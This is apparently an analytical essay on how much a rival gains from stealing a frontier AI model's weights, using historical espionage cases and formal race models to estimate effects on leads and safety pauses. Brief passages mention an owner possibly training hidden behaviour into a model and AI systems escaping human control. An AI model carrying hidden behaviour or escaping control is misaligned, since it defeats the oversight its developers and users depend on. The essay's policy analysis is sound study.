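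A gain of 15% over two decades is about three-quarters of a per cent a year. It was also very cheap. The American Economic Association puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the foreign intelligence service's operational budget in the late 1980s was a few tens of millions of marks. So a state can profit greatly from theft and still remain far behind.

The estimated effect depended heavily on how far East Germany was behind West Germany. It was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest as in the quarter where it was furthest behind. In the furthest-behind quarter, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers far behind the West, unlike those nearly level with it, could not use what they received.

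For AI, this finding and the argument about alternatives point in opposite directions. A Chinese developer six to nine months behind has engineers who can make good use of a stolen model, but those engineers have already built good models of their own. East Germany had fewer alternatives, because a Western embargo kept much advanced technology out. Glitz and Meyersson tested whether spying helped more in industries that imported relatively little, and found no clear difference. This is mild evidence that having alternatives doesn't reduce the value of theft, but it may not apply to AI. An imported machine and a stolen manual can be worth more together, whereas a company that runs the better of two models has little use for the other.

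Most of what the spies sent was probably worth little. From 1980 the Stasi graded its information, and only 2.8% of the graded items were "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect per item, while the middle grades, which made up most of the total, had no clear effect at all. (Items of low value also appeared to help, which is hard to explain.)

### When copying replaces research

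East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents of their own. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson simulated what would have happened if East Germany had stopped spying. The productivity gap would have grown by about 0.083 on a logarithmic scale if the country's own research had stayed the same, but by 0.061 if that research had recovered, as their estimates imply it would. The loss of domestic research therefore offset about a quarter of the benefit of spying.

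The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work they discuss, judged the programme more harshly. She thought it ultimately failed because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs, and because East Germany spent money on stealing technology that it could have spent on developing its own. The productivity figures support her point about East Germany's own research, but not her conclusion that the programme failed.

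Soviet bloc countries copied IBM's computers, which slowed East Germany's fall behind the West but didn't stop it, in an industry where the West kept bringing out something better. By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 machines a year. About two-thirds of the information that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry concerned computers, electronics and office machines. West Germany's productivity in that industry rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached 6.6 times without spying.

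A company that knows what it is missing can send spies back for it. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. During 1988, about a year and a half later, two informants delivered manufacturing technology, information on integrated circuits and a memory chip. According to the Stasi's records, this partly fulfilled the request.

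### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design, which Soviet intelligence had received from two separate spies. In all, the spies supplied perhaps 10,000 pages.

Most people who have tried to say how much time this saved have settled on one or two years:

- Ord (2022), in a study of the bomb's development, gives one to two years as the usual estimate and notes that the historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two.
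- The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who worked on the bomb, thought one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017).
- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same range for the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone in a 1950 interview, which the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* summarises.
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate for Fuchs of six months to two years.
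- The historian David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years.

These estimates are informed guesses, and they may not be independent of one another. Flerov also had a reason to give a low figure, because Soviet scientists resented the suggestion that spies had done their work for them.

A saving of one to two years means that the Soviet programme, counted from its sharp expansion in 1945, went 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast as it would have without spying. That is about the same as the marginal gain calculated for stealing Anthropic's newest internal model. The similarity is a coincidence, but the Soviet case gives some sense of how much a gain of that size can matter. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a forum post on what the case implies for AI, argues that getting the bomb even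 slightly earlier mattered, because without it Stalin might not have backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

Part of the saving came from learning which route to take. Ord reports that the Soviet programme learned in March 1943 that reactors could produce plutonium for a bomb. According to Rhodes, it might otherwise not have learned this until August 1945. The information was especially useful because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from its poorer ore, but would have struggled to separate enough uranium-235 for the simpler kind of bomb. The stolen knowledge partly made up for the shortage of materials, as better software might for a shortage of chips.

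The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spying saved any time. Soviet scientists couldn't be sure that the documents were genuine, so they checked and adapted everything, which may have taken as long as working it out themselves. He does think the spying greatly reduced their uncertainty. The forum post's counterargument is that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This seems right, but Gordin's point probably explains why 10,000 pages didn't save more time.

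### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Documents also omit tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe as knowledge that exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. The standard example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. In a newspaper article about their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that the Soviet copy of the atomic bomb took slightly longer to make than the American original, even though Fuchs had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Much of that time is explained by the Soviet Union's need to rebuild after the war and produce its own plutonium, but its engineers also had to develop skills that the Americans already had.

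Dennis collects further cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had full access to the documents of the first, at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

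The Livermore case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the designers were trying new materials and techniques rather than copying a bomb that worked. But it does show that documents about old designs don't make people good at producing new ones, which is the relevant lesson for a thief that wants to train the successor to a stolen model.

Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to cause more early failures, higher costs and delay in a weapons programme, but not to stop it. For a stolen model, this would mean that f starts low and rises with practice.

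### A bomber and a stealth fighter

Copying went better when the Soviet Union had the object itself. Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the USSR* recounts that it kept three American B-29 bombers that had landed near Vladivostok during the war, and that engineers took one apart to copy it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* reports that they had flyable copies within two years and that more than 270 were in service by 1950.

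The Soviet engineers still had a great deal to work out. American sheet metal came in thicknesses that Soviet factories didn't make, so they had to recalculate the strength of parts and bring new alloys into production. This work modernised the entire Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers. Unlike East Germany's spying, which displaced research, copying the bomber taught Soviet industry new skills, probably because nobody could build it without first learning how to make its parts.

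Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that such copying has become much harder since. A thief gains an advantage over an inventor only if its own industry can use foreign designs and the knowledge behind those designs spreads easily. They think growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. As the number of components grows, they can interfere with one another in many more ways, and engineers learn to prevent this mainly through experience.

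Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to imitate a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships despite significant obstacles. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage and access to global suppliers. In a Washington Post article about the same research, they single out jet engines, which China couldn't yet make powerful and reliable enough. They also accept that stolen details could be decisive near the end of a project. Engineers on the F-117, another American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost.

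This evidence ends in 2018, and two programmes, one for battleships and one for fighters, can't establish a general rule. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) is less reassuring. It argues that Soviet spies often failed to get useful technology, but that China can learn much that a spy's documents leave out because it is part of the supply chains and research networks through which technology moves. This seems to describe AI better, since Chinese and American developers learn many techniques from each other's papers.

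### Losses without gains

A more recent study, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025), examines both the victims and the beneficiaries of economic espionage. It covers 164 publicly known cases against American companies, and China was the beneficiary in about 80% of them. Victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years of a successful theft. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully showed no such fall, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused it.

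They then compared exports of products in the targeted industries with exports of closely related products. Ten years after the first theft, American exports had fallen by 60%. Chinese exports had dipped and recovered, with no net gain. The Chinese result is consistent with the thieves being unable to make full use of what they took, but it is much less certain than the American one. Chinese exports rose in industries where the spying had failed, so something other than theft was affecting them.

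Revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that stolen technology stays valuable longer in industries that change slowly. AI companies spend very heavily on research and their industry changes very quickly, so a single stolen model should lose its value unusually fast.

### Why the cases disagree

How much a theft helped depended heavily on whether the thief could already do most of the work. The Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and Holloway thought Soviet scientists could use the American documents because their own work was already so advanced. East Germany gained most in the industries where it was nearly level with the West. By this standard, DeepSeek or Alibaba would be well placed to benefit from stolen weights, but a country with no frontier developer would not.

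The value of a copy also depended on how fast the technology was changing. The Soviet Union got most of what it wanted from copying the 1945 bomb, because the design still worked as an atomic bomb in 1949. But a copy of an IBM computer was out of date by the time a factory could make it in quantity. AI is much more like computers in this respect, so a thief that needed two years to reproduce a stolen model would gain little from it.

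Copying has sometimes weakened the thief's own research. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017) notes that spying competes with domestic research, and that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. A manager with a fixed budget can copy this year's foreign product or fund research that may produce a better one later, and copying is safer. A company that sold a stolen model as its own, or skipped a training run because it had one, would face the same temptation, and its engineers would lose practice at training large models. Running copies of the model as research workers has the opposite effect, because it makes the thief's own research cheaper.

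### A model is not a blueprint

In nearly all these cases the thief still had to build what the stolen information described. Fuchs's description of the bomb was no use without plutonium, nor are a fighter's plans without engines. A stolen model is already finished, and needs only chips and a program to run it. Gilli and Gilli note that a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in a jet engine part can significantly affect the whole system. Weights, by contrast, can be copied exactly, however complicated the process that produced them.

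The closest comparison may be Dennis's example of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone with a little training could use. Training a model similarly puts skills that programmers learn by practice, such as guessing where a bug is likely to be, into a file that other people can run. This is the main reason to think that know-how protects the original owner of a stolen model less than it protected the makers of bombs and aircraft.

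Having the expert doesn't guarantee quick progress, though. As Dennis points out, Britain had Fuchs himself after the war and the Soviet Union had only his documents, yet Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952. Britain's programme had fewer resources, and Fuchs was one man, whereas a thief can run thousands of copies of a model. But like Britain, the thief would have the expert without the organisation the expert had worked in.

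The forum post on nuclear espionage describes research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as the most important tacit knowledge in AI and the hardest for spies to transfer. Kirgis and colleagues' tests showed that current models have little of it, so a thief would still depend on the taste of its own researchers. If those researchers are worse at choosing experiments than the owner's, the thief's work goes more slowly with or without the stolen model. Weaker taste, like a shortage of chips for experiments, helps keep the thief behind but doesn't by itself make the theft less valuable.

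### What a rival developer would have to replace

A large developer already has its own version of most of what premise 1 lists. It has software for running big models, but would need to change that software to run the stolen one, especially on different chips. Those changes could take a while if the architecture is unfamiliar and the thief has no code. Outside programmers needed a fair amount of work to get Google's open-weight Gemma running properly, even with a paper that described it and an imperfect program to start from.

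The training environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, matter less than they seem to, because their effect on the stolen model is already in its weights. The thief needs its own environments only to train the model further or to build a successor.

Agent tools are a more serious obstacle. Developers train models to work with particular tools, such as a specific command for editing a file, and an internal model may depend on systems that exist only inside the company that made it. In another organisation, it might call tools that aren't there or misread the results of those that are. The thief could write substitutes for the missing tools, guided by the model's attempts to use them, or train the model to use new ones.

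Unfamiliar code would probably cause a longer-lasting loss. *AI 2027* attributes part of Agent-1's skill at AI research to training on OpenBrain's codebase, and the model would not have been trained on a thief's code. But models can read code as they work, and the same company's products help thousands of customers whose private code was not in the training data. The owner's advantage is probably largest for unusual, undocumented internal systems and small for ordinary programming.

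Staff need time to learn how to manage a model. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, which suggests that access to a good model isn't enough. But Chinese developers have already had practice. Alibaba and SenseTime have used Claude in their research and engineering, so if a Chinese company stole Anthropic's next model, its staff might already have worked with earlier Claude models for a year or more.

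Whether the thief also gets the code depends on how long it has access. The Soviet and East German spies supplied their governments for years. A state with similar access to an AI company could take the serving software, agent tools and internal documentation as well as the weights, and its engineers could ask for whatever was missing, as Carl Zeiss Jena did. The argument that a lack of know-how would slow the thief is much stronger when the thief had only one chance and took only the weights.

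Unlike a blueprint, a stolen model can also help with its own installation, by writing the missing software and adapting the thief's tools. *AI 2027* supposes that DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well. That is plausible for a developer with code and good engineers, though the model can't help much until a first, slow version is running. The thief would also worry less than Soviet physicists did about whether the stolen material was genuine, because it could test the model within hours on problems with known answers. It might still worry that the owner had trained in some hidden behaviour, and keep the model away from its most sensitive work.

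For a leading Chinese developer that also stole some of the code, f might be 0.7 to 0.9 after the first month or two. On the late-2026 figures, this would cut the marginal gain from 1.53 to between 1.25 and 1.44, before accounting for any chip shortage. With the weights alone, f could start below the break-even point of about 0.44, and the thief would then do better to keep using its existing model until the stolen one worked properly. These values of f are guesses, because the historical evidence is in years saved or productivity gained, and f can't be calculated from either.

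A rival's lack of know-how should matter less as models improve. A model that needs people to divide up its work, supply the right tools and check the results depends heavily on the organisation around it. One that could learn a new codebase and build its own tools would lose much less of its usefulness if stolen.

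## How long the gain lasts and what it does to a lead

A thief can do research faster than before and still fall further behind the owner. The gap between them depends on how fast each does research and on whether the thief can steal again.

### One theft closes the gap once

Suppose a rival is nine months behind the owner and progresses at 60% of the owner's pace. It steals the owner's newest model and takes a month to get it running. For the next six months the stolen model raises its pace to 80% of the owner's, a marginal gain of a third. After that the rival has other models just as good and drops back to 60%. The table measures the gap in months of the owner's progress:

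| Months after the theft | Gap without the theft | Gap with the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 1 |
| 7 | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 19 | 9.4 |

The gap starts to grow again as soon as the model is running, and after two years the thief is about as far behind as it was at the start. It is still 9.6 months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. The jump accounts for 8.4 of those months, and the faster research adds only 1.2 because the speedup ends so soon.

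Real gaps have not grown like the one in the middle column. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, although American companies have far more chips. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. A follower has more to learn from a leader that is further ahead, so diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as it closes. If the leader moves at speed ν, the follower's own research moves at speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the gap drifts towards a resting level of

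G* = (ν − a) / δ

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If speeds are constant and the leader's is 1, these figures imply that the follower's own speed, a, is about 0.2 and the monthly diffusion rate, δ, is about 0.13, so about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion.

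With these numbers, a theft that closed the gap completely would lose half its effect in about five months. The follower would be 3.3 months behind after half a year and 4.8 months behind after a year. If the stolen model permanently made the follower's own research 50% faster, the gap would eventually settle at 5.25 months instead of 6, because that research supplies only one-fifth of the follower's progress. If that share were three-fifths, the gap would settle at 1.5 months. Nobody has measured the share. Gan's figure of four-fifths for the rest follows from the two judgements, but the evidence on distillation suggests that Chinese developers do a good deal of original work.

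### Could the rival steal again?

A thief that could repeat the theft would stay close behind. In the example above, stealing a new model every six months would keep the gap between 1 and 2.2 months. The thief would never catch up, because each stolen model would be a month old by the time it was running. Each later theft would gain the thief only 1.2 months, compared with 8.4 for the first.

*AI 2027* has only one theft of weights, and a contributor to the scenario gave two main reasons in a forum exchange. First, after losing a model, the company and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. Second, China would be only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so a second theft would gain it little at a much higher cost. The example supports the second reason, although in the scenario AI advances far more in a month of 2027 than it does in a month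 now.

Another commenter, who read the scenario before publication, guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of a later model's final training, and probably the full weights too. This commenter had become less confident that the improved security would hold. OpenBrain has only three main models before it becomes properly secure in December 2027, so two thefts would take two of the three. But the commenter also noted that an operation lasting months can happen only a few times before very powerful AI arrives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that less ambitious operations than stealing weights might still eliminate a substantial part of a developer's lead.

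The idea that spying may not keep up with faster research is older than the scenario. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that at several points in the industrial era the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Spying would not speed up as much as research, because spies would still be dealing with human institutions and much the same internet. A leading project might therefore go long enough without a serious leak to build a lead of that size.

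He also imagined leaks, sales and spying cutting a one-year lead to six months, and thought six months would still be worth 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. By his own factor of 10 to 100, it would be worth 5 to 50 years, which may not be enough. A few months later he found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone finds one new idea a month, a company with 12 secret ideas is a year ahead. If everyone finds ten a month, the same 12 ideas put it just over a month ahead. A lead in time therefore shrinks when the whole field speeds up, unless the leader produces a large share of the new ideas and keeps them secret. He still thought it would matter that spying couldn't keep up with research, but he no longer knew whether this would be enough to preserve a lead.

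### What the victim does next

A company that discovers a theft will probably tighten its security, which can slow its own research. Anthropic has already delayed a training run by about two months, partly to protect its weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that protecting AI systems from capable states is very hard but sometimes worth doing, and that weights in particular are a good thing to protect. He is responding to people who think that developers can't protect their systems from such states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

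The example allows a rough comparison between the lead lost to theft and the lead lost to security rules. The theft immediately cut the owner's lead by 8.4 months. Security rules that slowed its research by 10% would cut the lead by 1.2 months a year, so they would save more of the lead than they lost, on average, if they reduced the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 14 percentage points. Rules that slowed research by 30% would have to reduce that chance by 43 points, which would be hard to achieve.

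The same rules protect less of the lead if the company adopts them only after the theft. A second theft six months later would shorten the owner's lead by 1.2 months, while a 10% slowdown over those six months would shorten it by 0.6. To break even, the rules would have to cut the chance of that theft by half.

The victim might also retaliate with sabotage, which the contributor to *AI 2027* said the scenario hadn't explored very thoroughly. *AI 2027* assumes that each side's attacks and defences roughly cancel out, but if attacking were easier than defending, both projects could slow down a great deal. The thief might then lose more from retaliation than it gained from the stolen model.

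*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games it covers. It also ranks such theft among the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. Games show what players consider sensible, which is some guide to what governments might do, but not to how often they would do it.

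A theft can also damage later attempts at cooperation. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that the exposure of the atomic spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.

### Two developers and an uncertain lead

In the examples so far the owner stays ahead, but tlevin, a user of the forum LessWrong, described a situation in which even a modest gain for the thief could do a great deal of harm. In it, a leading company or country has a model that can automate 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a significantly better model and another four to train one that is basically superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

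A rival with the first model's stolen weights and a fifth of the leader's compute takes 20 months for each of the two steps, or 40 months in total. Without the weights, it would first need about 18 months to build a model as good as the leader's, for a total of about 58 months. The theft therefore makes the rival 58 / 40 = 1.45 times as fast, which is close to the marginal gains estimated for late 2026. On these central figures, the leader still finishes 32 months before the rival.

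But neither side knows the figures. The leader's 80% range for how long the rival would take once it has the first model is 5 to 80 months, and its range for how long the rival would need to build that model is 12 to 24 months. A cautious leader plans for the low end of each range. With the theft, tlevin puts the leader's safe margin at 5 months, less than the 8 it needs at full speed. Without the theft, the margin is 12 + 5 = 17 months.

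These ranges don't quite fit together. Five months is the low end for a single step, and the rival has to take two. If both steps went as quickly as that, the rival would need 10 months with the stolen weights and 22 without them:

| | With the theft | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's central estimate | 40 months | 58 months |
| Leader's safe margin, as tlevin gives it | 5 months | 17 months |
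| Leader's safe margin, counting both steps | 10 months | 22 months |

With the correction, the leader can barely stay ahead after the theft if it works at full speed. The main result doesn't change, because the theft still shortens the lead by 12 months. Suppose the leader wanted to spend half of its compute on safety, and this doubled the time it needed from 8 months to 16. On either count, it could do this and stay within its safe margin only if the theft had not happened.

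It would also have less time to negotiate. In the scenario, neither side can reliably check whether the other is keeping a promise, such as to spend half its compute on safety testing. They might need a year or more to develop a way to check and to agree on how to share power and benefits. Each is terrified that the other will reach superintelligence first, so both are likely to act on the low ends of their ranges.

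How serious this danger is depends on why the leader is uncertain. If the leader doesn't know how hard the next two steps are, the rival gains no advantage if they turn out to be easy, since they would be easy for both. A rival with a fifth of the compute would still take five times as long, and the leader could spend nearly four-fifths of its compute on safety and finish ahead. The rival can win only if it has more chips than the leader thinks, finds a shortcut that the leader misses, or steals again. The leader could therefore recover much of its lost margin by learning more about the rival, which might be easier than preventing the theft.

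### Leaks in formal models of races

Gan's model gives another estimate of how much time a theft takes from a cautious leader. A leader that stopped completely would stay ahead for

T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

months, where G is the gap when it stops. With the figures above, T is about 12 months. If a stolen model made the follower's own research 50% faster without changing the gap, T would fall to 9.7. If the theft also halved the gap, T would be 6.4. In Gan's main example, two countries can sustain an agreement to pause only while each has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating, so such a theft would rule out the agreement. That threshold rests on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the direction is plausible. The closer the follower is, the less time the leader has to notice a secret project and react.

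Gan also estimated how much stopping leaks would help. Halving diffusion lengthened the leader's longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15, and cut the probability of catastrophe from 29% to 18% if the leader used the whole pause. Both probabilities come from a scenario in which development without any pause is extremely dangerous, so they are a poor guide to the actual risk.

Other models give different answers on whether a smaller lead is more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the risk is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's projects and are close together. Spying tends to bring about all three. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that when the rivalry is moderate, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a theft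 that let it catch up would add to the danger. But a very hostile laggard that is far behind may decide that cutting corners on safety is its only chance, so narrowing the gap could make it more careful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence for this last effect. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous move, so a former leader that felt threatened might start developing unsafely too. We can't infer from a simplified game which effect would be larger between states.

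A theft also shows the thief how good the leader's secret model is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower risk, because competitors compete harder if they discover they are close and less if they discover they are far apart. Running the stolen model also closes much of the gap, so theft seems more likely to raise risk.

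Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If either gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is high enough, self-interest alone makes them hold back. Restraint is harder to sustain if each can hide its newest capabilities for a time, because a company that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Spying could help by exposing hidden progress, but inspectors could provide the same information without handing over the model.

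### The case for a smaller lead

Some people think that easy theft would make AI development safer. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and there is less reason to race, though it doesn't claim that better security is harmful overall. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* considers the extreme case, in which anyone could steal any model and hardly anyone would have a reason to pay for training one.

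The threat of theft doesn't seem to have discouraged investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent billions on models they probably can't protect from a capable state. A state that steals a model and keeps it secret does little to reduce the owner's sales, so the owner can still profit from training the next one.

A better version of the argument concerns the balance of power. Ted Hall was a young physicist who gave American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. He said at the time that he didn't want the Soviets to be open to blackmail at a peace conference, and half a century later he suggested that a lasting American monopoly might have led to nuclear war. In the discussion of tlevin's scenario, another commenter guessed that the best outcome would be for major nations to have access to each other's models. Countries that can't see what models a rival has may assume the worst and race harder,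 much as they might if they couldn't count its warheads.

tlevin replied that counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any, while taking its model does. Warheads also do little to help a country build more of them, and a few thousand are enough, whereas a country that holds a research model and doesn't use it may fall behind one that does. But tlevin agreed that more projects might be better if AI systems were unlikely to escape human control and people were likely to use them to seize power. IFP, the Institute for Progress, also lists the concentration of power in a leading company among the risks of automated research. It nonetheless wants the United States to extend its lead, partly by protecting model weights, to gain time and leverage for managing those risks. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up, a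 policy that would also protect Anthropic's business.

A lead of a few months may not be enough for anyone to dominate in the near future. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* points out that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. That delay is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which need little new equipment, or about AI that could speed up weapons development. The argument for balance is also weak in tlevin's scenario, where the rival is still 32 months behind on the central estimates after stealing the model. The rival would be too far behind to reliably check the leader, but close enough, given the uncertainty, to frighten the leader into going faster.
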